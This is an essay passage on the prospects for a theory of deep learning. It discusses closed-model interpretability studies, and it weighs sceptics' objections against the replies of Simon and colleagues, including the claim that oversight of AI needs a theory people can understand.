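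The table's two largest studies of the internals of closed models, on influence functions and sparse autoencoders, came from the companies that built those models. By comparison, *Usable XAI* (2024) applied EK-FAC to open models with up to 13 billion weights, and had to use a fine-tuning dataset whose training examples were known. Outsiders can't repeat the measurements on the closed models, so they have to trust the companies' results or test the same method on a smaller open model.

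### The sceptics' case

Many researchers doubt that these obstacles are temporary. Their most basic argument is that decades of work haven't produced a theory. Simon and colleagues, who respond to several of the doubters' arguments, answer that large networks have only recently provided so many regularities to explain, that many more researchers now work on the problem, and that other sciences also took decades. This is a fair reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that a theory exists.

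A more specific objection is that theorists understand only primitive systems, such as networks without nonlinearities, which are very far from language models. Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They expect the path to language models to be long, but argue that theories of individual parts can be useful in the meantime. Their examples include rules for scaling hyperparameters, new optimisers and methods that use the neural tangent kernel to trace outputs to training data. These tools show that theory can be useful, but they are weaker evidence that the parts will combine into a theory of the whole, especially since researchers still disagree about why μP, a hyperparameter scaling rule, works.

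Other sceptics say that only a model's high-level behaviour matters, or that the field really needs a theory of data. Simon and colleagues respond to the first objection by adding psychology, the study of a model's goals and personality, to their comparison with physics and biology, and they think all three are necessary. They agree that a theory of data is needed, but say it must be joined to a theory of how networks learn from data. Both replies are reasonable, but in making them Simon and colleagues concede that the mathematics of training alone will not explain what a language model does.

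The last objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that human experts will make the breakthroughs with AI's help, but this forecast could easily be wrong. They also argue that to oversee AI systems, people need a theory they can understand. That argument holds even if an AI discovers the theory, provided people can follow and check it.
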